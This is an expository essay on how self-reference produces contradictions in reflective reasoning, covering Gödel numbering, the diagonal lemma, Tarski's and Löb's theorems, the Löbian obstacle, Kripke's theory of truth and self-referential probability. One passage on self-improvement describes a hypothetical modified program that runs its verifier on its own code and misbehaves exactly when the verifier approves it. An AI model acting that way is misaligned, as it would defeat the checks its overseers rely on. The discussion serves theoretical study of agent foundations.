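# Restricting Self-Reference to Keep Reflective AI Reasoning Consistent

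## How self-reference makes a reasoning system contradict itself

Self-reference occurs when a sentence, a theory or a computer program refers to itself. Any system capable of reflective reasoning, which means reasoning about its own beliefs, proofs or future actions, depends on it. Self-reference is also an old source of contradictions, the best known of which is the liar paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), scholars often credit this paradox to Eubulides the Megarian, who lived in the 4th century BC. It concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then what it expresses is the case, so it is not true. If it is not true, then what it expresses is again the case, so it is true.

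In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski turned the liar paradox, which had mostly been a puzzle about language, into theorems about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules of inference. A formal system is inconsistent if it proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so its conclusions carry no information. Gödel's and Tarski's theorems imply that a system can become inconsistent by accepting obvious-looking principles about itself, such as "whatever I prove is true". Researchers who want AI systems to reason about themselves have therefore looked for restrictions that keep the reasoning consistent. Some proposals add levels or gaps to the notion of truth, some replace true and false with probabilities, some let a device answer certain questions at random, and some treat beliefs as prices in a market. They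 differ in how much a system can still conclude about itself.

### Why an agent would reason about itself

Classical decision theory mostly avoids the problem by placing the agent outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to playing a video game, where players can hold the whole game in mind without having to think about themselves. A real agent is part of its environment, so an accurate picture of the world has to include the agent and its decisions.

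To speak of truth, a reasoning system must be able to make general claims about which sentences are true. A shopkeeper who takes over a stockroom, for example, may want to rely on "everything in last night's inventory is true" without reading out every line. An agent that installs a new database or proof checker in itself may likewise want to endorse all its entries or results at once.

Introspection means having correct beliefs about one's own current beliefs. A traveller who doesn't realize they don't know the platform may walk to the wrong train instead of checking the departures board. Similarly, a planning agent has to notice that it doesn't know something before it can set aside time to find out.

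Self-prediction means having correct beliefs about one's own future actions or outputs. Some people put their alarm clock across the bedroom because they predict that they would otherwise switch it off and go back to sleep. Most plans with more than one step depend on such predictions, as when someone buys paint on Friday because they expect to paint on Saturday.

Self-trust means accepting the conclusions of one's later self, or of a successor that reasons the same way, without redoing the reasoning. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a visitor to a new city plans the driving route but not every step, and leaves the rest to their future self. An agent that rewrites its own code needs much more of this trust, because if it could predict every decision its successor would make, the successor would hardly be an improvement.

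### Sentences as numbers

The liar sentence works in English because English has the phrase "this sentence", which the language of arithmetic lacks. Arithmetic has symbols for zero, "the next number" (a stroke, so that 0′ is one), addition, multiplication, equality, and logical words such as "not" and "for all". Its sentences are only about numbers. Gödel got around this by letting numbers stand for sentences.

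The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes a simple code that assigns each symbol a number, such as 1 for "0", 2 for the stroke and 5 for "=", so that a string of symbols becomes a list of numbers. The list is combined into a single number by raising the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, in order, to the powers in the list and multiplying the results. The sentence "0 = 0" becomes the list 1, 5, 1, which is coded as 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Decoding works because every number above 1 factors into primes in only one way. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the list 1, 2 and the expression 0′. Other codes would also work if coding and decoding were mechanical. Computers similarly store text as long strings of zeros and ones.

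Once each sentence has a code number, facts about sentences become facts about numbers. Negation, for example, corresponds to a function from a sentence's code to the code of its negation. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it has a code number too, and a machine can check whether a given list is a proof. Arithmetic can therefore express the relation "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y". It can then express "the sentence with code y is provable" as "there is a number that is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y".

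### Building a diagonal sentence

The diagonal lemma is the device that replaces the phrase "this sentence". Write ⌜D⌝ for the numeral that names the code number of a sentence D. The lemma applies to any formal theory F that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and to any formula A(x) that expresses a property of numbers. It states that there is a sentence D for which F proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

D is provably equivalent to the claim that D's own code number has the property A. Such a sentence is called a diagonal sentence.

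The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the full construction, which relies on substitution. Replacing a formula's variable with a numeral is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can express it. Let sub(m, n) be the code number of the result when the numeral for n replaces the variable in the formula with code m. Here m and n can be the same number.

1. Form the formula B(x): "the number sub(x, x) has the property A".
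2. B(x) is a formula like any other, so it has a code number. Call it k.
3. Put the numeral for k into B(x). The result is the sentence B(k): "the number sub(k, k) has the property A". Call this sentence D.
4. Calculate sub(k, k). The formula with code k is B(x), and putting k in for x produces B(k), which is D. So sub(k, k) is the code number of D.

F can carry out the calculation in step 4, so the equivalence follows. *Self-Reference and Computability* (2026), lecture notes from Berkeley's CS 70, gives an English counterpart. It is an instruction to print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotes, followed by that same instruction in quotes. Anyone who carries it out prints exactly the text they started with.

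Some diagonal sentences are harmless. Let A(x) be "x is even". The lemma produces a sentence D that is provably equivalent to "the code number of D is even". Under the prime-power code every code number is even, because the first symbol always contributes at least one factor of 2. So D is true, F proves it, and no contradiction follows. Whether a diagonal sentence leads to a contradiction depends on the property used to build it.

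Logicians often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions against reading much into the phrase, since the lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing. Having the same truth value is enough to derive a contradiction.

### Truth: Tarski's theorem

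A truth predicate for a language is a formula Tr(x) that holds of the code numbers of the true sentences and of no others. At the least, it should satisfy

Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A

for every sentence A of the language. This requirement is schema T. It amounts to the platitude that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Suppose that a theory contains enough arithmetic and proves every instance of the schema. Apply the diagonal lemma to the property "not true" to obtain a liar sentence λ. The theory then proves three things:

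1. λ ↔ ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. λ ↔ Tr(⌜λ⌝), by schema T.
3. Tr(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝), from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 is a contradiction, so the theory is inconsistent. This is Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. It rules out any formula of arithmetic that defines arithmetical truth. It also rules out adding a new symbol Tr to the language and adopting schema T for all sentences, including those that contain Tr.

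The proof uses only diagonal sentences, schema T for every sentence, and the ordinary rules of logic, so a consistent theory of truth has to weaken at least one of them.

Gödel had found a version of the result himself in 1930, while trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory by arithmetical means. Many philosophers in Vienna at the time distrusted the notion of truth, and he worked hard to avoid it, using provability instead, which arithmetic can define.

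### Provability: Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, and write □A for the arithmetical sentence that expresses "A is provable in T". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses the easily missed distinction between "T proves A", which is a statement about T made from outside, and □A, which is a sentence in T's language that can appear as a line in T's own proofs.

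Three facts connect the two, and logicians call them the derivability conditions. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the reasons for each.

- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A. An actual proof of A has a code number, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of A.
- Distribution: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). To get a proof of B, put the proofs of A → B and of A end to end and add B as the last line. T can formalise this recipe.
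- Internal necessitation: T proves □A → □□A. Here one has to carry out the argument for necessitation inside T itself, which takes about a dozen tedious pages for Peano arithmetic.

Reflection principles link what a system concludes to what it asserts about its own conclusions. One such principle is □A → A, "if A is provable, then A", for every A. Someone who believes that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true accepts it as an outer principle, about the system. For it to be an inner principle, the system T must prove it. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves □A → A only when T already proves A.

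The proof imitates Curry's paradox, an argument that seems to establish any claim at all, such as that the moon is made of cheese. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, the moon is made of cheese". Suppose C is true. Then the conditional that C expresses holds, and so does its first half, so the moon is made of cheese. This shows that if C is true, the moon is made of cheese. That conditional is C itself, so C is true, and therefore the moon is made of cheese. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable" and the claim about the moon with an arbitrary sentence A. Assume that T proves □A → A. Then each of the following lines is a theorem of T.

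1. S ↔ (□S → A). The diagonal lemma supplies S, from the property "if x is provable, then A".
2. S → (□S → A). This is one direction of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → A)). Necessitation, from line 2.
4. □S → □(□S → A). Distribution, from line 3.
5. □S → (□□S → □A). Distribution again, from line 4.
6. □S → □□S. Internal necessitation.
7. □S → □A. From lines 5 and 6.
8. □A → A. The assumption.
9. □S → A. From lines 7 and 8.
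10. S. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
11. □S. Necessitation, from line 10.
12. A. From lines 9 and 11.

The proof introduces the assumption only at line 8. Any theory that meets the derivability conditions can prove the earlier lines, and the remaining steps are routine.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which A is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is then equivalent to ¬□⊥, "no contradiction is provable", which is T's statement of its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, T also proves ⊥. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the consistency statement as an axiom produces a stronger theory, but the same limit applies to that theory.

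The result depends on how one expresses provability. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant under which a sentence counts as provable if it has a proof and no disproof with a smaller code number. For a consistent theory this variant picks out exactly the same sentences as the ordinary notion, yet the theory can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. This helps little, because the variant fails the derivability conditions, which describe things a reasoner would normally want to do with its own proofs, such as combining two of them.

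An agent that acts only on what it can prove may have to decide whether to let its later self act on proofs in the same theory. To trust its later self, it would want to know in advance that whatever that self proves is true, but Löb's theorem implies that it cannot prove this within the theory. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering a change to its own source code cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. AI researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle. It means that a proof-based agent can approve only successors whose logic is weaker than its own.

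### Knowledge and belief

Löb's proof works for any □ that obeys the derivability conditions, whether or not it stands for provability. An idealised agent's beliefs are an obvious candidate. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) works this out for the standard logics of knowledge and belief. These assume that the agent believes whatever the logic proves (necessitation), draws the consequences of its beliefs (distribution), and, when it believes something, also believes that it believes it (introspection, which corresponds to internal necessitation). Logics of knowledge, such as S4 and S5, add that whatever the agent knows is true. If the agent can also form diagonal sentences, Löb's theorem then makes every sentence provable. The belief logic KD45 adds only that the agent never believes a contradiction, but with diagonal sentences it is also inconsistent, by the argument for Gödel's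 second theorem.

The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for reflective agents because they rest on one of these logics. This is right for agents that can do arithmetic about their own sentences. But the logics are consistent in their usual form. They treat belief as an operator on sentences rather than a property of code numbers, so they provide no way to build a diagonal sentence.

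Richard Montague showed in 1963 that a knowledge predicate leads to contradiction even without assuming introspection. His proof needs four assumptions: what is knowable is true; that principle is itself knowable; the theorems of arithmetic are knowable; and the consequences of knowable sentences are knowable. Take a sentence κ that is provably equivalent to "κ is not knowable". If κ were knowable, it would be true, and therefore not knowable. So κ is not knowable, which means that κ is true. But this proof uses only knowable premises, so κ is also knowable, which is a contradiction.

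### A program that contradicts its predictor

The same argument has a computational form that bears on self-prediction. The counterpart of the diagonal lemma is Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. In CS 70's formulation, for any program P(x, y) there is a program Q(x) that behaves exactly as P(x, y) does when y is the code of Q. A programmer can therefore write a program as though it already had access to its own source code.

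Suppose that someone offers a program Predict. It takes the code of any program that outputs 0 or 1, it always halts, and it returns the output correctly. By the recursion theorem there is a program Q that does the following:

1. Obtain the code of Q.
2. Run Predict on that code.
3. Output 0 if the prediction is 1, and output 1 if the prediction is 0.

Since Predict always halts, so does Q, and the prediction about Q is wrong either way, so no such Predict can exist. In 1936, Alan Turing used the same method to prove that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. His proof uses a program that runs forever if the test returns "halts" and stops otherwise.

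The argument works only if Q has access to its predictor. An outside observer can wait for Q to finish and read off the result. An agent that predicts itself cannot do this, because its decision may depend on the prediction. It also cannot predict itself by simulation, because if Predict works by running Q, then Q starts Predict, Predict starts Q, and neither ever returns an answer.

Ordinary competition produces the same structure as the contrary program, which can look contrived, as Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) show in *Reflective Oracles*. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each pick heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the first plays heads and the second predicts it, the second plays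 tails. But if the first predicts that, it plays tails too, which contradicts the prediction the second relied on. No pair of choices is compatible with both players predicting correctly. Demski and Garrabrant give a version without computers, in which a cartographer has to map a road that is still under construction, while the builders can see the map and are determined to prove it wrong.

More computing power does not remove the contradiction. A machine with a halting oracle, a device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts, can predict ordinary programs. But as Fallenstein and colleagues point out, it cannot in general predict another machine that also has the oracle. Predicting probabilities instead of definite outcomes is not enough by itself either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine that queries an oracle on whether its own probability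 of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. A yes makes the machine certain to output 0 and a no makes it certain to output 1, so either fixed answer is wrong. The oracle can avoid the contradiction only by answering this query with a fair coin toss.

The recursion theorem also matters to agents that modify themselves. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses it to study agents that must verify a proposed change before adopting it, by checking a relation between the present agent and the modified one. The theorem could make trouble for this check because it allows a contrary program, in this case a modified program that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves exactly when the verifier passes it.

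### Why not forbid self-reference?

A diagonal sentence contains no visible self-reference, so the natural response of banning sentences and programs that refer to themselves is hard to apply to sentences. The sentence D in the construction above is an ordinary, if enormous, statement about numbers. It contains the numeral k, which is the code number of the formula B(x) and not of D, so a filter that rejected every sentence containing its own code number would let D through.

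Excluding diagonal sentences requires weakening the arithmetic itself, and very little arithmetic is enough to produce them. The diagonal lemma already holds in Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms governing the next-number operation, addition and multiplication, and no induction. The standard proofs of Gödel's second theorem need somewhat more, though still much less than Peano arithmetic. The same results apply to theories about other subjects, such as set theory, if Robinson arithmetic can be translated into them.

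Some useful theories are too weak to produce diagonal sentences. The arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its language, and a mechanical procedure can decide which. The same holds for the elementary theory of the real numbers and for elementary Euclidean geometry. An agent limited to these theories could settle many questions about shapes and distances, but it could not describe step by step what an arbitrary program does, because that description requires the arithmetic that yields diagonal sentences. It therefore could not reason in general about software, including its own.

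Forbidding programs to run on their own code does not help either. CS 70 shows that the "easy" halting problem, which asks only whether a program halts on the input 0, is also unsolvable. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that has both built in, ignores its own input, and runs P on x. The new program halts on 0 exactly when P halts on x, so a solution to the easy problem would also solve the original one.

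Even a ban that caught every loop of reference might not prevent contradictions. In 1985 Stephen Yablo described an infinite list of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are untrue. If one of them is true, then all the later ones are untrue, including the next one. But for the next one to be untrue, some sentence after it must be true, which is a contradiction. So none of them is true. But then all the sentences after the first are untrue, which is what the first one states, so the first one is true, and this is also a contradiction. Philosophers still dispute whether the list hides some self-reference, but no sentence on it refers to itself or to any sentence before it.

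## Truth predicates with levels or gaps

Diagonal sentences are hard to remove, so most theories of truth avoid Tarski's theorem by weakening either schema T or the rules of logic. Tarski kept ordinary logic and restricted the schema by sorting sentences into levels, an approach called stratification. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), Saul Kripke instead let a single truth predicate apply to sentences of its own language, but had to leave some of them neither true nor false. Later authors have applied both ideas to degrees of belief, where they bear on whether an agent can have correct beliefs about its own confidence.

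### Tarski's hierarchy

Start with a language L₀, such as the language of arithmetic, that has no word for truth. Add a predicate Tr₁ that applies only to sentences of L₀, and call the enlarged language L₁. Then add a predicate Tr₂ for the sentences of L₀ and L₁, and so on. "2 + 2 = 4" belongs to L₀, and "'2 + 2 = 4' is true₁" belongs to L₁. Schema T becomes

Trₙ₊₁(⌜A⌝) ↔ A, for every sentence A of Lₙ.

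The diagonal lemma still works in these languages. Applied to the property "not true₁", it produces a sentence λ₁ that is provably equivalent to ¬Tr₁(⌜λ₁⌝). Tarski's proof would get a contradiction by applying schema T to λ₁, but the schema for Tr₁ covers only L₀, and λ₁ is in L₁ because it contains Tr₁. Tr₁ holds only of sentences of L₀, so it doesn't hold of λ₁, as λ₁ states. So λ₁ is true, and L₂ can express this as Tr₂(⌜λ₁⌝).

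The main attraction of the hierarchy is that it is easy to keep consistent. The facts about numbers determine which sentences of L₀ are true. Those sentences determine what Tr₁ applies to, which determines which sentences of L₁ are true, and so on. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) proves a related result about a stack of truth predicates with axioms for "not" and "or" at every level. However many levels the stack has, it proves no arithmetical sentence that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, so it is consistent if Peano arithmetic is.

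The hierarchy needs a lowest level to avoid paradox. In Yablo's list, each sentence states that all the later ones are untrue. The list fits into a hierarchy that descends forever, where each truth predicate applies only to languages further down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a contradiction still follows, although no sentence refers to its own level or a higher one.

An agent that uses the hierarchy can never assert that all its conclusions, including that assertion, are true. It has to make each such claim one level above the conclusions the claim covers, much as in ladders of theories where each theory can prove the soundness only of those below it.

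Another way to restrict schema T within ordinary logic is to use a single truth predicate instead of levels, and require the schema only for sentences built without negation. This is consistent, and it excludes the liar sentence because that sentence contains "not". But it also excludes sentences such as "nothing in yesterday's log is true", which an agent might have good reason to use.

### Truth for sentences of limited complexity

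Arithmetic contains a hierarchy of this kind without any new symbols. Logicians classify its sentences by how often they alternate between "there is a number" and "for every number". The simplest sentences involve searching only up to a fixed bound, as in "some number below 100 is its own square", so a machine can check them case by case. A Σ₁ sentence puts "there is a number such that" in front of a checkable condition, and a Π₁ sentence puts "for every number" in front of one. "This program eventually halts" is Σ₁, while "this program never deletes the backup" is Π₁. A Σ₂ sentence begins "there is a number such that for every number", and each higher level adds another alternation.

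For each n, arithmetic can define truth for Σₙ sentences with a formula that is itself Σₙ. This predicate again doesn't cover the liar, since a sentence that denies its own Σₙ truth negates a Σₙ formula and is therefore Πₙ. But Kripke notes that arithmetic still contains sentences that ascribe truth to themselves, because truth for Σ₁ sentences is itself Σ₁.

An agent has to recognise which sentences are true as well as define truth. Cantone, Omodeo and Savino (2026) worked out in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary* for which classes of sentences a program can list every truth without listing a falsehood. It can do so for Σ₁ sentences. Each of these is true if some number meets a condition the program can check, so the program tries numbers until it finds one that does.

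No program can list exactly the true Π₁ sentences. Being on a program's list is a Σ₁ property, so not being on it is Π₁, and the diagonal lemma produces a Π₁ sentence G that is equivalent to "G is not on the list". If G were on the list, it would be true, and therefore not on the list. So G is not on the list, which makes it a true Π₁ sentence that the program misses. From Σ₂ upwards, the set of truths is also too complex for any program to list. An agent that waits long enough can therefore confirm any true claim that a program eventually does something, but no reliable procedure confirms every true claim that a program never does something.

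### Two speakers who contradict each other

Kripke's main objection to Tarski's hierarchy is that speakers usually don't know which level they need. Suppose someone claims that everything Richard Nixon said about Watergate is false. The word "false" must be at a higher level than all of Nixon's statements. But Nixon may have said that Haldeman, his chief of staff, told the truth when he called someone else a liar, and the speaker can't trace every such chain. If the speaker picks too low a level, the claim doesn't cover some of Nixon's statements.

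Sometimes no assignment of levels lets two statements apply to each other as their speakers intend. Suppose John Dean, Nixon's White House counsel, asserts that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each means to include the other's assertion. If the two assertions are on the same level, neither applies to the other. If one is higher, only the higher one applies to the other. Yet both can have clear truth values. If Dean has said at least one other thing about Watergate that is true, then Nixon's assertion is false, regardless of the truth value of Dean's claim about Nixon. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, then Dean's claim is true. Two AI systems that audit each other's reports could easily end up in the same position.

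Kripke also argued that we can't tell from a sentence's wording whether it is paradoxical. Suppose Jones's only statement about Watergate is that most of what Nixon said about it is false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. These statements are usually unproblematic, but they become paradoxical if exactly half of Nixon's other statements about Watergate are true and half are false. If Nixon's statement about Jones is true, then most of his Watergate statements are true, so Jones is wrong and Nixon's statement about him is false. If it is false, then most of his Watergate statements are false, so Jones is right and Nixon's statement about him is true.

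Even experts overlook such cases. Kripke repeats an anecdote in which Bertrand Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell regarded that answer as the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. But if all Moore's other statements were true, his answer was paradoxical, not simply false.

### Checking for loops

Tracing which sentences refer to which and rejecting any loops does not reliably prevent these problems when reasoners who have each checked only some of the documents share conclusions. Sandro Hawke considered this method in *First-Order Logic with Quotation (for the Semantic Web)*. The Semantic Web is an effort to publish web data in a form that programs can reason about. One of his slides, W3C's *Automatically-Stratified Truth Predicate*, gives the rule that any documents containing a reference loop are false, followed by an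 example of how the rule fails. Jacob reads half of the documents, finds no loops and draws conclusions. Kevin does the same with the other half. Jacob trusts Kevin and uses some of his conclusions, and the combined reasoning is unsound.

An August 2002 email by Hawke contains a loop that would serve as an example. The first sentence states that the second is true, the second that the third is true, the third that the fourth is true, and the fourth that the first is false. If Jacob has the first two sentences and Kevin has the other two, neither sees a loop. The slide adds that Jacob and Kevin may be the same process at different times. An agent that keeps reading therefore faces the problem even if it never relies on anyone else.

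The check is also too strict, because it rejects harmless loops like the one between Nixon and Dean. Hawke was open to ruling out only the paradoxical loops if someone found a good reason to allow the others. But telling them apart is hard, because whether a loop is harmless can depend on facts outside it, as with Nixon and Jones. Logicians also have not fully worked out which patterns of reference can lead to paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a widespread conjecture that every such pattern contains either a loop or a structure like Yablo's list.

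### Kripke's construction

Kripke's own theory starts from how one might explain the word "true" to someone who doesn't know it. The rule is that you may call a sentence true exactly when you may assert it, and you may deny that it is true exactly when you may deny the sentence. Someone who accepts "snow is white" then learns to accept "'Snow is white' is true". If "snow is white" appeared in the *New York Daily News* on a certain day, they can also accept "some sentence in that day's *Daily News* is true", and then "'Some sentence in that day's *Daily News* is true' is true".

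While this process is under way, many sentences don't have a truth value yet. To combine them with sentences that do, Kripke used the strong three-valued logic of Stephen Kleene, who also proved the recursion theorem. It has the following rules:

- "Not A" is true if A is false, false if A is true, and undefined if A is undefined.
- "A or B" is true if at least one of the two is true, even if the other is undefined. It is false if both are false, and otherwise undefined.
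- "A and B" is false if at least one of the two is false, true if both are true, and otherwise undefined.
- "Some" works like a long "or", and "every" works like a long "and".

At stage 0, the truth predicate Tr is undefined for every sentence. At each later stage, Tr is true of the sentences that were true at the previous stage, false of those that were false, and undefined for the rest. The table shows the values of a few sentences at the first stages.

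| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "2 + 2 = 4" | true | true | true | true |
| B: "A is true" | undefined | true | true | true |
| C: "B is not true" | undefined | undefined | false | false |
| "A, or the liar" | true | true | true | true |
| The liar: "This sentence is not true" | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| The truth-teller: "This sentence is true" | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

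Once a sentence has a truth value, later additions to Tr can't change or remove it, because Kleene's rules assign a value only if it would be the same whether the sentence's undefined parts turned out true or false.

The stages continue beyond the finite ones. In the endless list that begins with A, "A is true" and "'A is true' is true", each item gets its value one stage after the item before it. At every finite stage some items are therefore still undefined, and so is the sentence "every sentence on this list is true". Kripke combined the results of all the finite stages into a further stage, called ω, at which that sentence becomes true, and continued from there. In Tarski's hierarchy the same sentence would need a language above infinitely many others, and Kripke complained that the existing literature defined only the finite levels.

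The process must eventually stop, because otherwise it would run out of sentences to decide. At that point, "A is true" is true exactly when A is true, and false exactly when A is false, so the language contains its own truth predicate. Kripke called this a fixed point, because another round of the process changes nothing. It is the least fixed point, meaning that every other fixed point keeps all its values and may add more. He called a sentence grounded if it has a value at the least fixed point.

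The liar is not grounded. Suppose it first had a value at some stage. The liar is the negation of "the liar is true", so "the liar is true" would also have a value at that stage. But Tr only takes over values from earlier stages, so the liar would have had a value at an earlier stage, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to the truth-teller.

If we start the construction with Tr true of the truth-teller, it ends in a different fixed point, where the truth-teller is true. We can make the truth-teller false in the same way. But the liar has no truth value in any fixed point, which is how Kripke defined a paradoxical sentence. He thought the least fixed point was probably the most natural model of truth, but didn't insist on it.

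The construction also handles the Nixon and Dean example. Suppose one of Dean's other statements about Watergate becomes true at stage n. Then Nixon's assertion becomes false at stage n + 1. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is false, Dean's claim becomes true once all of Nixon's statements have values, at stage n + 2 at the earliest. If neither man has said anything else about Watergate, both assertions stay undefined. The sentences still have levels, but these depend on the facts, so nobody has to choose them in advance. One can also define Tarski's finite levels within the theory. For example, "true₁" can be defined as "true and not containing the word 'true'".

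The resulting logic is weaker. "Either the liar is true or it is not true" is undefined, even though it has the form of a logical law. Kripke mentioned an alternative by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which counts a sentence as true if it is true under every way of filling in the gaps. This keeps all the laws of ordinary logic, but "A or B" can then be true when neither A nor B is.

No program can carry out Kripke's construction, so an AI system could use it only as a standard of correctness. Stage 0 already requires the truth value of every arithmetical sentence, and Cantone and colleagues show that no program can list even the true Π₁ sentences without error.

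### The revenge problem

In Kripke's theory the liar has no truth value, but the language he constructed can't express this. "The liar is not true" is the liar itself, so it is undefined. If we add a predicate that correctly expresses "undefined", we can form the strengthened liar, "This sentence is either false or undefined". If it is true, it is false or undefined, and if it is false or undefined, it is true, because that is what it states. Whatever status a theory assigns to the liar, a new sentence about that status brings the contradiction back. Philosophers call this a revenge problem.

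The difficulty arises because Kripke's construction depends on sentences keeping the truth values they receive. "Undefined" would apply to many sentences at stage 0 and then stop applying to them as they received values. We can still use a richer language to say that the liar is undefined, but this amounts to adding a level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kripke's admission that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us."

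For a reflective agent, the revenge problem is a failure of introspection. An agent confined to Kripke's language has no opinion about the liar sentence and cannot record that it has none. A traveller who doesn't realise they don't know which platform their train leaves from is better off, because they could still find out that they don't know.

Gaifman (1992), in *Pointers to Truth*, answered the problem by assigning truth values to individual occurrences of a sentence. If "The sentence on line 1 is not true" is written on both line 1 and line 2, the occurrence on line 1 has the value GAP and the occurrence on line 2 is true. A reasoner can therefore report the gap in the same language. However, it has to keep track of where each sentence appears, because copying a sentence to another line can change its truth value.

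The philosopher Graham Priest holds that the liar sentence is both true and false. This requires a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other sentence. One such logic keeps Kleene's rules, but its third value means "both true and false" instead of "undefined".

The revision theory of truth, which Nuel Belnap and Anil Gupta set out in 1993, keeps two truth values and ordinary logic. It starts from a guess about which sentences are true and revises it repeatedly, so that at each stage Tr holds of exactly the sentences that were true at the stage before. "'2 + 2 = 4' is true" soon becomes true and stays true, the truth-teller keeps its initial value, and the liar alternates between true and false forever. This describes well how a person thinks through the paradox, but it is hard to justify choosing any one stage as correct. Campbell-Moore notes this problem for a probability version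 of the theory in *Self-Referential Probability* (2016). One form of that version derives a sentence's probability from the fraction of stages so far at which the sentence was true. For a sentence that is true at every other stage, this fraction approaches one half.

### Ranges of probability

Self-reference causes similar trouble for degrees of belief. Campbell-Moore adapts an example about Alice, who is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is bad at pretending. So she will get the promotion exactly if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. Suppose Alice knows all this and is always certain what her own degrees of belief are. If her degree of belief is below 1/2, she is certain that it is, so she is certain that she will be promoted, and her degree of belief is 1. If it is 1/2 or more, she is certain that she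 won't be promoted, and her degree of belief is 0.

In a language with a probability predicate P, the diagonal lemma produces the probabilistic liar π, a sentence provably equivalent to P(⌜π⌝) < 1/2.

A hierarchy of probability predicates would exclude π, but Campbell-Moore argues in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) that it would also exclude too much else. Suppose that Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith unexpectedly wins, he has made a claim about his credence in that claim itself. Treating probability as an operator, as the usual logics treat belief, also excludes π, but makes it hard to express general claims such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something".

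Campbell-Moore's solution is to run Kripke's construction in many possible worlds at once. Each world has its own probability distribution over the worlds, which represents what the agent would believe there. Suppose the agent gives three worlds a probability of 1/3 each, and at some stage a sentence A is true in one, false in another and undefined in the third. Whether A becomes true or false in the third world, its probability will be at least 1/3 and at most 2/3. So "the probability of A is at least 0.3" becomes true, and "the probability of A is at least 0.7" becomes false. "The probability of A is at least 0.5" stays undefined until A has a value in the third world.

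The lower end of A's probability range is the probability of the worlds where A is true, and the upper end is 1 minus the probability of the worlds where A is false. If A has a value in every world, the two ends are equal, so ordinary sentences get a single probability. For example, someone draws a ball from an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls and tells the agent only that it isn't yellow. The agent's probability that the ball is blue is 1/2, and at the next stage the agent is also certain that this probability is 1/2. But the liar is undefined in every world, so its range is 0 to 1. The same is true of π in the least fixed point.

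A range from 0 to 1 doesn't help an agent decide whether to accept a bet. The agent isn't even certain that the liar sentence is either true or not true, because the lower end of the range for that claim is also 0. However, the ranges can satisfy a natural requirement called the Gaifman condition. Under this condition, the probability that some number has a property must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has it. Some other theories of self-referential probability violate this badly, giving probability 1 to the claim that some number has a certain property but probability 0 to the claim that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has it, however large n is.

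### Introspection with a truth predicate

In its usual form, the principle of introspection has two halves. If the probability of A is at least r, the agent is certain that it is. If the probability of A is not at least r, the agent is certain that it is not. Campbell-Moore proposes to put a truth predicate into both conditions:

- If it is true that the probability of A is at least r, the agent is certain that it is.
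- If it is true that the probability of A is not at least r, the agent is certain that it is not.

The change makes no difference for grounded sentences. It matters for sentences like the liar because of how Campbell-Moore obtains her final model. After reaching a fixed point, she closes the gaps by treating every undefined claim about truth or probability as not holding. The resulting model obeys ordinary logic, and in it the probability of the liar is not at least 1/2, because the construction never established that it is. The usual principle would require the agent to be certain of this, which is impossible in such a model. The amended principle requires nothing here, because the truth predicate applies only to what the construction has established. Campbell-Moore proves that the amended principle holds for every sentence, provided that the agent is certain in each world which probability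 distribution it has there.

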